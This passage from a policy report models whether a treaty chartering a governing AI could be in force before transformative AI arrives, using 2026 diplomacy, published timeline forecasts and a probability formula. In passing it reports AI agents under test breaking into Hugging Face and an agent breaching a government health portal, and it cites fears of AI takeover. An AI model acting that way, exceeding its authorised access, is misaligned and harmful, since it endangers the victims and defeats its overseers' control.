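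A treaty can follow soon after a hotline. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline on 20 June 1963 and initialled the Partial Test Ban Treaty five weeks later. But that treaty followed years of talks and built on an existing draft, whereas the United States and China have published no draft treaty on AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

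After the September summit, Trump told reporters why he was avoiding deeper cooperation: "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot" (quoted in The Irish Times).

### Calls for a UN institution

Other governments asked for much more that September. Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" during the UN General Assembly. Its first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union. They wanted mandatory independent safety tests before companies deploy new models, and a system for governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and call states together when AI reached certain capability levels.

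The 22 leaders were responding partly to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their joint call came about ten weeks after the attack. Governments agreed on two conventions within five months of Chernobyl, but they had guidelines to build on. The leaders had no comparable guidelines and were asking for much more intrusive controls.

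Support among the countries that might found an AGI project was mixed. Germany, Canada and Australia, three of the nine founders in Forethought's draft treaty, signed the call. The United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, which are also founders in the draft, did not sign, and neither did China or India.

A few days after the call, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said the UN should consider treating AI as it had treated climate change, including through "a UN framework convention on AI safeguards". Governments negotiated the UN climate convention in about 15 months, adopted it in May 1992 and had it in force by March 1994. But the first binding limits on emissions, in the Kyoto Protocol, took effect almost 13 years after the convention was adopted. Governments could negotiate a framework convention on AI fairly quickly if they left the powers that are hard to agree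 on to a later protocol, but a chartering treaty would consist mostly of those powers.

The United States rejected this approach. Trump told the General Assembly that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that discussions of AI at the UN must not "drift toward global governance".

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took almost the opposite position, calling for "a consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". But a consensus rule would let China block anything it disliked. China also risks little by supporting global rules while the United States is refusing them, so its statements are weak evidence of what it would accept in real negotiations.

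### Does anyone have a mandate to negotiate a chartering treaty?

There is no public evidence that any state or international body has a mandate to negotiate a treaty chartering a governing AI. A few governments could be working on such a treaty in private, as Jean Monnet and his colleagues worked on the plan for the Coal and Steel Community before France proposed it. The table shows how far the public processes are from such a mandate.

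| Process | First official step | Position in late November 2026 | What a chartering treaty would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons talks | First meeting, May 2014 | Experts have until 2028 to write an instrument | A new mandate, because this one covers only weapons |
| Council of Europe convention | Feasibility study, 2019 | Adopted, with one of five ratifications | A separate treaty, because this one creates no governing AI and excludes defence |
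| US–China dialogue | Summit agreement, September 2026 | An incident channel and exchanges of views | An agreement to negotiate, and other countries at the table |
| Call for control of frontier models | Leaders' statement, September 2026 | A request to explore an institution | A government willing to propose a chartering treaty, and a forum for the talks |
| UN framework convention | Singapore's suggestion, September 2026 | An idea in a speech | A General Assembly resolution or another invitation to negotiate |

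The institution in the leaders' call comes closest, but it would inspect companies that build AI, not create an AI with authority of its own. Governments could agree to such inspections and still reject a chartering treaty.

Governments could start talks without a mandate, but the lack of one shows how early the process is. For the ten earlier treaties with a dated first proposal, the median time from proposal to talks was about 7.5 years, counted in calendar years. The pandemic agreement was the quickest, at about 15 months. If talks on an AI institution followed the September 2026 call as quickly, they would open around the end of 2027.

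### Is interest growing fast enough to matter?

Interest in controlling AI has grown quickly compared with most earlier fields. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They promised to cooperate on AI risks but set no binding rules. Less than three years later, 22 leaders were asking for mandatory tests and a possible international institution. By comparison, governments took almost eight years after the first scientific warning about ozone to start treaty talks.

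Governments moved even faster on atomic energy. Baruch presented his plan ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, but it failed, so early interest is a poor guide to whether a treaty will follow.

US opposition probably matters more than growing interest elsewhere. The 22 leaders could persuade the General Assembly to open talks without the United States, and those talks might produce useful safety standards, but a chartering treaty would still need US participation. The autonomous weapons talks seem a better guide to this problem than the Council of Europe convention, which avoided much of it by leaving out defence and most research.

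American policy could change, as Soviet policy on atmospheric nuclear tests did, perhaps after a serious AI accident. The July attack on Hugging Face has not changed it yet. If Trump keeps his present position, the United States will not join talks on a chartering treaty until his successor takes office in January 2029.

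## When might transformative AI arrive?

Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research, or even most office work, well before January 2029, while others expect nothing comparable until about 2050. None of them is forecasting transformative AI itself, so what each date implies about its arrival depends on the event being forecast.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over its own development. The group used to focus on an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, the group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave mid-2028 as his median date for an automated coder (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their dates only slightly in *Q2.5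 2026 Timelines Update*, and Halstead gave a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030. Their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

On 10 November the group moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when two stronger systems will arrive. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second is a "top-expert-dominating AI", which would beat top human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work. All six authors think the first will probably arrive in 2027, and they give the second a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

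Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, has two questions on when general AI will arrive. A "weakly general" system has to pass several tests, including a Turing test (persuading judges that it is human), a school maths exam and an old video game. The "first general AI system" also has to do well at coding and have robotic capabilities, according to the Longterm Wiki. In July 2026, the site's question list showed median forecasts of August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the first general system. Both are slightly later than the early 2025 forecasts of October 2027 and July 2032.

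The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do agree by then, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good forecasting record.

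In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 1,714 people who publish AI research gave a median estimate of 2047 for when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (Wesney 2026, in *Futures of Intelligence*).

AI companies also publish targets and predictions. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an analysis from the safety research group Redwood Research, called this unlikely. A company's target is weaker evidence than a probability because it is a goal and may also help the company attract investors.

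In the table, a forecast that gives only a year counts to the middle of that year.

| Forecaster | Made | Event | Date | Years from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 | About 0.2 |
| AI Futures Project | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (likely, without a slowdown) | During 2027 | 0 to 1 |
| AI Futures Project | Nov 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI (35–65% chance, without a slowdown) | Before 2028 | 1 |
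| OpenAI (target) | 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Mar 2028 | 1.3 |
| Kokotajlo | Apr 2026 | Automated coder (median) | Mid-2028 | 1.5 |
| Metaculus | Jul 2026 | Weakly general AI (median) | Aug 2028 | 1.7 |
| Halstead | Aug 2026 | Automated coder (60% chance, without a slowdown) | Jan 2030 | 3.1 |
| Metaculus | Jul 2026 | First general AI system (median) | Oct 2032 | 5.8 |
| Superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | AGI (median, if before 2100) | 2047 | 20.5 |
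| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines better at every task (median) | 2047 | 20.5 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Apr–May 2026 | AGI (median, if before 2100) | 2050 | 23.5 |

The 2050 figure leaves out the 20 per cent chance that the panel never agrees on AGI this century. Multiplying by 0.8 to account for this lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 from 50 to about 40 per cent. The same adjustment to the experts' conditional quartiles gives a 20 per cent chance by 2039 and a 60 per cent chance by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine median answers to two separate questions.

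### Why the dates are so far apart

Some of the gap comes from definitions. When the AI Impacts survey asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the median forecast moved from 2047 to 2116. The respondents are unlikely to have expected a 69-year wait between the two, so their answers probably depend a lot on wording.

Different definitions explain only part of the gap between these forecasts. A top-expert-dominating AI is a harder milestone than the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, because it has to beat top experts and not just very good professionals. Yet the AI Futures Project gives it at least a 35 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, while the expert panel's answers imply only about a 20 per cent chance of reaching the easier milestone by 2039.

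Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether AI will speed up AI research. Suppose AGI needs ten more years of progress at the historical pace. If AI permanently doubles that pace, AGI arrives in five years. If the pace instead doubles again every year, researchers make two years of progress in the first year, four in the second, and the last four in the first half of the third, so AGI arrives in two and a half years. Someone who expects this feedback can agree with a sceptic about how much work is left and still give a much earlier date.

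The feedback could also weaken, because research needs ideas and computing power for experiments, and the easiest improvements may run out. Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up overall progress by 1.7 times is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, since extra productivity helps less when staff are waiting for experiments to finish.

People also disagree on how well benchmark results predict performance in real work. A benchmark usually has a clear task and a checkable answer, but many jobs involve vague instructions, colleagues, and mistakes that nobody notices for months. A system could therefore pass all the tests in a Metaculus question and still be unable to replace most workers.

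### Is progress actually speeding up?

The most important new evidence is from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen people and examined data on unreleased models. Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, they found that the company's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

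METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it saw no significant bottleneck for the next twelve months. But outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative.

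The estimate also depends on METR's analytical choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across those choices, and only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also says that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

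This report was the biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's new dates. The group read it as showing that AI now speeds up progress by 1.7 times. In August, the chance of that happening by November was less than 4 per cent under even the group's most aggressive model, so either the model was badly wrong or the measurement is off. Lifland and colleagues looked mainly for faults in the model and came to no firm conclusion about them, so a partly redacted report seems too little evidence for shifting their dates by several years.

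The expert panel, by contrast, has underestimated progress on software tasks, the part of its forecast that can be measured so far. METR measures "time horizons", the length of software task, timed by how long it takes a human expert, that a model can complete with a given success rate. The panel's median prediction for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours at 80 per cent success. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts may still be right about 2050, since software is only one kind of work.

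The best measurement that counts against fast progress is a METR study of programmers at work, which found that AI made them only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks this estimate is too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In April, Anthropic's employees reported that AI made them about four times as fast.

This difference matters because the AI Futures Project uses the speedup in a simple forecast. It assumes that the speedup minus one, u − 1, doubles at a steady rate. The time until an automated coder is then:

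time = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Here u is the speedup today, U is the speedup that an automated coder would provide, and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimates in August were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months. This gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. Changing only today's speedup gives these dates:

| Speedup in August 2026 | Months to an automated coder | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (employees' reports) | 13 | September 2027 |
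| 2 times (Kokotajlo) | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 times (METR, high end) | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 times (METR, low end) | 44 | April 2030 |

Disagreement about how much AI helps programmers today therefore moves the date by more than two and a half years. Even the lowest measurement gives 2030, far earlier than the expert panel's median for AGI. Sceptics have stronger grounds to question the steady doubling, which nobody has observed for very long, or the idea that automating code leads quickly to automating everything else.

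### Should anyone trust these forecasts?

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. Metaculus once predicted weakly general AI for January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, but its median is now more than two years later. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

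Applying that ratio to OpenAI's target, which is 15 months away, would give a date between March 2028 and September 2030. Todd's rule is about short-term predictions, so it may not work for something this ambitious. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes that no group's forecasts are especially reliable, and that the forecasts neither establish nor rule out AGI arriving soon. A government planning a treaty would be unwise to rely on a single row of the table.

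### Which event is the deadline?

The obvious deadline is the arrival of an AI able to govern. It would need good judgement on law, economics and security, and would have to keep following its charter when it had the power to ignore it. No forecast in the table is for an AI that meets both requirements. Top-expert-dominating AI comes closest in ability, but it could still be untrustworthy.

AI could start speeding up research much earlier, because that takes a narrower set of skills. It can write code and run experiments inside one company, where staff can check much of its work. It doesn't need to understand politics or get authority from a government.

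This acceleration has probably begun in a weak form. METR heard that AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers and does little fully autonomous research. According to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Even so, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. A stronger form would begin with a superhuman AI researcher, when the company no longer needs people to keep the research going.

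The third possible deadline is the moment when one company or government is so far ahead that it no longer needs anyone else's consent. Acceleration can bring this closer even if the leader gains no time on its rivals. If everyone moves four times as fast, a six-month lead equals two years of progress at the old pace. A large enough advantage in hacking or weapons design might be decisive, and neither requires an AI that could run a country. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the *AI 2027* scenario, in which the US government sees the chance of a decisive advantage before superintelligence arrives.

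But acceleration doesn't guarantee a decisive lead. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October that AI was already speeding up the company's training too, according to *2027* by the newsletter writer therandomarchivist. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training method for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. The leader might also still depend on other countries for chip-making. If several powers stay close in AI capability, they will still need each other's consent after AI research is automated.

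The choice of deadline matters more if these events are further apart. In early 2025 Metaculus forecasters expected about 42 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence. The AI Futures Project now thinks a superhuman AI researcher and an AI that can automate all white-collar work could both arrive in 2027. If the gap were only months, a treaty that missed the first deadline would have little chance of meeting the last. Governments might still finish a treaty after acceleration began if the gap were several years and nobody had a decisive lead.

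An AI takeover would also end a treaty's chances as surely as a national lead would, because no state would be left to give consent. Lifland says he is very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months, and thezvi reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. These are among the most pessimistic views.

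The most important deadline for a chartering treaty is the moment one actor gains a decisive lead, because the treaty gets its authority from states that could otherwise refuse. Nobody in the table forecasts when that will happen, and outsiders might not notice until afterward. The best substitute that does have forecast dates is the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher. Those dates may be too early if rivals keep pace, in which case the later dates for general AI are more relevant. They may also be too late, since a government could abandon negotiations once it was confident of winning, even before it had a decisive lead.

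## Could a chartering treaty be finished first?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long a treaty chartering a governing AI would take. The closest estimate is for a narrower agreement between the United States and China, which Oliver Guest of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, studied in 2023. The two countries would ban AI training runs likely to produce dangerous systems, accept inspections, and keep AI chips away from countries that stayed out. Guest thought they would need about four years to sign the agreement.

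### Where the four years come from

Guest started with the average time that five groups of past agreements took, and gave each group a weight.

| Group of agreements | What the time covers | Mean (years) | Weight | Mean × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian agreements on long-range nuclear weapons | Start of formal talks to signature | 3.4 | 10% | 0.34 |
| First agreements on key types of nuclear weapons (SALT I, the INF Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty) | Start of formal talks to signature | 3.9 | 20% | 0.78 |
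| Inspection agreements between richer countries and the IAEA | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to entry into force | 9.4 | 20% | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | First written proposal to signature | 2.9 | 20% | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | First written proposal to signature | 3.2 | 30% | 0.96 |
| **Weighted average** | | | | **4.5** |

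The inspection agreements account for 1.9 of the 4.5 years, although they have only a fifth of the weight. Without them the average would be 3.3 years. They are an odd comparison, because the countries involved had already accepted inspections in principle when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required them to bring an inspection agreement into force within 18 months of starting talks. Their delays are still a bad sign for any AI treaty that puts off its inspection rules.

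Guest admits that the groups overlap. SALT I, a 1972 agreement on long-range missiles, belongs to two of them, and every agreement in the last group is also in the one above it.

The figures for the last two groups come from a dataset of 170 agreements on several subjects, described in Gilligan and Simonelli's *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*. *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli 2011) uses 168 of them to study what makes talks longer or shorter. The mean of 2.9 years is much shorter than the median of 9.5 years that ten famous treaties took from first proposal to adoption. Ordinary agreements are probably easier, and a written proposal can come long after someone first suggests the idea. The dataset also leaves out talks that never produced an agreement.

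None of the five groups covers digital technology, where the record is worse. UN experts first met in 2004 to discuss how states should behave in cyberspace. They took until 2015 to agree on eleven voluntary norms, and the UN process is still non-binding, according to *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion piece in The Indian Express.

### Fear as a reason for speed

Guest lowered the average from 4.5 years to about four, and gave a 90 per cent chance that the true time would be between two and eight. He counted from a "risk awareness moment", after which people are so worried about extreme risks from AI that drastic measures become possible. He lowered the estimate mainly because he expected frightened governments to work faster than those in his five groups, though he noted that they might also stall while they learned which safety measures work.

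His other adjustments were smaller. Language models might help negotiators find compromises, and researchers could prepare some of the work in advance. But AI is somewhat harder to verify than many weapons, and governments seem to have made fewer international agreements since the Cold War.

Guest's four years cover only the time until the agreement is signed. He gave a 70 per cent chance that, within six months of signing, it would be in force or countries would mostly be following it informally. That estimate may be reasonable for limits on training, but informal compliance would help a new governing body far less, because such a body needs legal authority.

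### A harder treaty than the one Guest studied

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement similar to Guest's. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but people would keep access to current AI applications. Governments could sign this agreement without settling the main questions of a chartering treaty, which are who should control a superintelligent AI and what it could order governments to do.

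Guest also expected the bargaining to be nearly two-sided, with the United States first agreeing informally with its allies on what they wanted and then negotiating with China. He gave at least a 40 per cent chance that any resulting agreement would start out less formal than a treaty. A charter would be hard to set up through a less formal agreement because the institution it creates has to outlast the governments that signed it.

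A permanent treaty may take much longer to negotiate. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, studied a random sample of agreements on different subjects. Those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term. A government that expects to be bound by a clause forever has more reason to fight over it. But permanent agreements may also deal with more important subjects, so the lack of an end date may not explain the whole difference.

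Ambitious content would add to the delay. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation*, another study of trade agreements, found that agreements with deeper provisions took longer both to negotiate and to ratify.

If Bearce and colleagues' doubling applied to Guest's four years, a permanent charter would take eight years to negotiate. Two years before the talks open and two for ratification would bring the total to twelve years. An interim charter like Forethought's might avoid the doubling, which would reduce the total to eight.

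### Would serious talks even start?

Guest gave a 40 per cent chance that the United States and China would negotiate seriously, but only if two conditions held:

- Policymakers and the public in both countries had become very worried about extreme risks from AI.
- At least ten experienced people were working full time to bring about the agreement, in a field that was willing to spend some of its credibility on it.

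Guest reached the figure of 42 per cent by multiplying two guesses. He thought it 60 per cent likely that the United States and some allies would agree on what they wanted from China, and 70 per cent likely that serious talks with China would follow. He relied on his own judgement because he could find no data on how often proposed agreements become real ones.

Guest counts talks as serious only if every side wants a deal so much that they would eventually reach one, unless a catastrophe came first. The 40 per cent therefore already allows for talks that open and then collapse, and the exchanges between Washington and Beijing in 2026 do not come close to qualifying. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the limited results of the September summit may be about as much as the relationship can support, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Days before the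 two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Washington moved to further restrict China's access to AI technology. The meeting produced no major breakthrough, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported.

The first condition has not clearly been met either. Xi Jinping called at the Shenzhen meeting for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Donald Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Tribune notes that Trump has continued to call the wider alarm about AI a "hoax". Using 40 per cent for a chartering treaty is therefore generous, because it assumes that both conditions hold and that starting negotiations on a charter is as easy as starting them on a training limit.

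### The chance that the treaty comes first

The time to a treaty and the time to advanced AI are both uncertain, and both could run over by much more than they could run under. A lognormal distribution suits quantities like this. It treats taking twice as long as the median as being as likely as taking half as long. If both times are lognormal and independent of each other, then:

P(treaty first) = Φ( ln(mA / mT) / √(sT² + sA²) )

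- **mT** is the median time to the treaty, in years. It has an even chance of taking longer than this.
- **mA** is the median time to the AI milestone, also in years.
- **sT** and **sA** are the spreads, meaning the standard deviations of the natural logarithms of the two times. A larger spread means more uncertainty.
- **ln** is the natural logarithm.
- **Φ** turns the result into a probability. Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below x.

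The formula works because the treaty comes first whenever the logarithm of the AI time is larger than the logarithm of the treaty time. Each logarithm follows a bell curve, so the difference between them does too, with mean ln(mA) − ln(mT) = ln(mA / mT) and variance sT² + sA².

Guest's range of two to eight years gives sT = ln(8/2) / (2 × 1.645), or about 0.42. The other spread, sA, is assumed to be 0.8, which puts 90 per cent of the probability between roughly a quarter of the median and nearly four times it. As a rough check, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert forecasts, restricted to outcomes in which AGI arrives this century, have quartiles of 2039 and 2065, which imply a spread of about 0.83.

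For example, suppose the median time to finish a treaty is eight years and the median time until transformative AI arrives is 5.9 years. Then ln(5.9/8) is −0.30, and dividing by √(0.42² + 0.8²), or 0.90, gives −0.34. The probability that the treaty is finished first is Φ(−0.34), or 37 per cent.

The table uses two treaty times. Four years is Guest's figure and ends at signature. Eight years allows two years before talks open, four from then to signature and two more to entry into force. Allowing only two years before talks is optimistic, since the median wait for earlier treaties was about 7.5 years. The last column multiplies the eight-year result by Guest's 40 per cent.

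| AI forecast | Median (years from November 2026) | Treaty signed first (mT = 4) | Treaty in force first (mT = 8) | In force first, with a 40% chance of serious talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher, AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 0.8 (assumed) | 4% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| AI that beats top experts at almost everything, AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 1.1 (assumed) | 8% | 1% | 0.6% |
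| Superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 2 | 22% | 6% | 2.5% |
| First general AI system, Metaculus | 5.9 | 67% | 37% | 15% |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute's experts, if before 2100 | 23 | 97% | 88% | 35% |

The 0.8-year figure corresponds to September 2027. Lifland and colleagues tried separate methods, which give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Even the latest date gives a treaty only about a 3 per cent chance of being in force first. The 1.1-year figure is the midpoint of the group's forecast of a 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028.

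These results depend on which event counts as the deadline. The top rows may be too pessimistic if rivals keep pace with each other, and the bottom row is too optimistic if one country gains a decisive lead before AGI.

### Which number matters most?

If transformative AI is forecast to arrive in 5.9 years, a treaty takes eight years, and there is a 40 per cent chance that talks happen, the treaty has a 15 per cent chance of being finished first. The next table changes one input at a time.

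| Input | Range tried | Chance that the treaty is in force first |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to AI | 0.8 to 23 years | 0.2% to 35% |
| Chance that serious talks start | 5% to 80% | 2% to 29% |
| Median time to the treaty | 12 to 4 years | 9% to 27% |
| Spread of the AI forecast (sA) | 0.4 to 1.2 | 12% to 16% |
| Spread of the treaty time (sT) | 0.42 to 1.2 | 15% to 17% |

The date when transformative AI arrives matters most, and its range comes from published forecasts. The chance of talks on a chartering treaty matters second most. Nobody has estimated it, so the range of 5 to 80 per cent is a wide guess.

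Which input matters most also depends on which forecast of AI progress is right. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, even governments certain to negotiate would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of finishing in time, so the odds of talks barely affect the result. If AGI is 23 years away, a treaty that governments seriously want will probably be ready, so the result depends almost entirely on whether they ever want one.

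Forecasts of AI's arrival date, the most important input, also change faster than diplomats can work. *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (Observer, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the *AI 2027* team judged progress to have been about two-thirds as fast as they had expected, and moved their forecast for AGI to between 2029 and 2032. With the middle of that range and a treaty that takes eight years, the formula gives a 29 per cent chance of finishing first, before allowing for whether talks start. With the same team's forecast for a roughly comparable system nine months later, it gives 1 per cent. A foreign ministry that planned around either number could easily find it out of date before talks began.

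Changing the spread in treaty times has little effect on the middle of the table but more on the top. For the thirteen well-known treaties that took effect, the spread in time from first meeting to entry into force was about 1.2, nearly three times the 0.42 implied by Guest's range. Using 1.2 raises the chance of finishing the treaty before a superhuman AI researcher arrives from 0.5 per cent to about 6 per cent, because very fast treaties become more likely. However, much of the extra spread comes from the unusually fast Partial Test Ban Treaty, and a charter for a governing AI is very unlikely to be that quick.

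In July 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) put the chance that both countries would belong to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development at 19 per cent by 2030, 30 per cent by 2035 and 40 per cent by 2040. Guest's 40 per cent and four years, counting from now, give 11, 38 and 40 per cent for the same dates. The two sets of figures are fairly close, but the Metaculus question would also count a modest agreement to monitor large data centres, so a charter that both countries joined must be less likely than these figures. Neither set covers a charter without China.

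### Would a shock help?

The formula assumes that the treaty's completion date is independent of transformative AI's arrival date. That is probably wrong, because the same event could hasten both. For example, an AI system might do something that frightens governments into negotiating and also shows rival developers that a much more capable system is within reach.

If such a shock halves the median times to both a treaty and AI, the ratio mA / mT stays the same, and so does the chance that the treaty comes first. A shock improves the odds only if it speeds up diplomacy by a larger factor than it speeds up AI, or makes talks more likely to start.

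Statisticians would describe the link with a correlation, ρ, between the logarithms of the two times. The denominator of the formula then becomes √(sT² + sA² − 2ρ·sT·sA). If ρ is 0.5, so that the two times tend to be short together or long together, the chance for an eight-year treaty changes as follows:

- It falls from 6 to 2 per cent when the AI median is two years.
- It falls from 37 to 33 per cent when the AI median is 5.9 years.
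- It rises from 88 to 94 per cent when the AI median is 23 years.

If the time needed to finish the treaty and the time until transformative AI arrives are positively correlated, whichever is more likely to come first becomes even more likely to, because it is rarer for one to be fast while the other is slow. The correlation therefore doesn't help a treaty that is already likely to come second.

The chance of serious talks probably also depends on when AI arrives. Governments may become frightened enough to negotiate only when dangerous AI is close and little time is left. In an invented example, AI is equally likely to be two or 23 years away, and the chance of serious talks averages 40 per cent. If that chance is the same in both cases, a treaty that takes eight years is finished first 19 per cent of the time. If it is 60 per cent when AI is near and 20 per cent when AI is far away, the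 average is unchanged but the treaty is finished first only 11 per cent of the time. Multiplying by a flat 40 per cent, as in the tables, therefore probably overstates the treaty's chances.

The events of 2026 fit this pattern so far, though one year of events can't establish a correlation. VOA describes the Hugging Face attack and an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health portal as the kind of incident that the new US–China channel might handle. But AI forecasts moved further than treaty-making did. In the few months that governments took to agree on that channel, the AI Futures Project cut more than a year from its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher.

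### How does a chartering treaty score on the conditions for speed?

The formula accounts for what makes some treaties fast only through the choice of mT. The next table rates a chartering treaty, as of late November 2026, on nine conditions suggested by the five fast treaties.

| Condition | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A shock | Partly | The Hugging Face attack alarmed many governments but did not change American policy |
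| Few essential parties | Yes | The United States, China and a few chip-making countries could be enough |
| Narrow scope | No | A charter has to settle control, powers, money, security and inspection |
| A text already drafted | Partly | Researchers have published drafts, but no government has adopted one |
| Cheap compliance | No | The leading country would give up control of its most valuable technology |
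| Simple verification | No | Inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than they can tell what it is training |
| A leading great power | No | The United States opposes global control, and China has proposed no charter |
| A deadline | No | Governments have not set a date, and nobody knows when AI will make a treaty too late |
| Objectors left out | No | The likeliest objectors are the countries the treaty needs most |

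That is one "yes", two "partly" and six "no". Of the five fast treaties, the Outer Space Treaty had the fewest "yes" ratings, with four. The ratings are rough, and someone else could reasonably change one or two, but the gap is wide.

A chartering treaty also does badly on the two conditions that the fast treaties most often shared, an existing draft and compliance that required little sacrifice. A few lawyers could improve the first by writing a draft, which needs no one's permission. The second is much harder to arrange, because a government that handed its best AI to an international body might be giving up the largest advantage it had ever held. It could still decide this was worthwhile if it thought it might otherwise lose the race or lose control of the AI.

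The single "yes" is less helpful than it looks, because two of the few essential countries are rivals. SALT II had only two parties, also rivals, and it never entered into force.

By the same standards, the Baruch Plan of 1946 would get three "yes" ratings. It followed the shock of Hiroshima, had few essential parties, and had the backing of the world's most powerful country. A chartering treaty would get two "yes" ratings if Washington changed its mind and led the effort.

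## Could AI be slowed, or treaty-making sped up, enough to matter?

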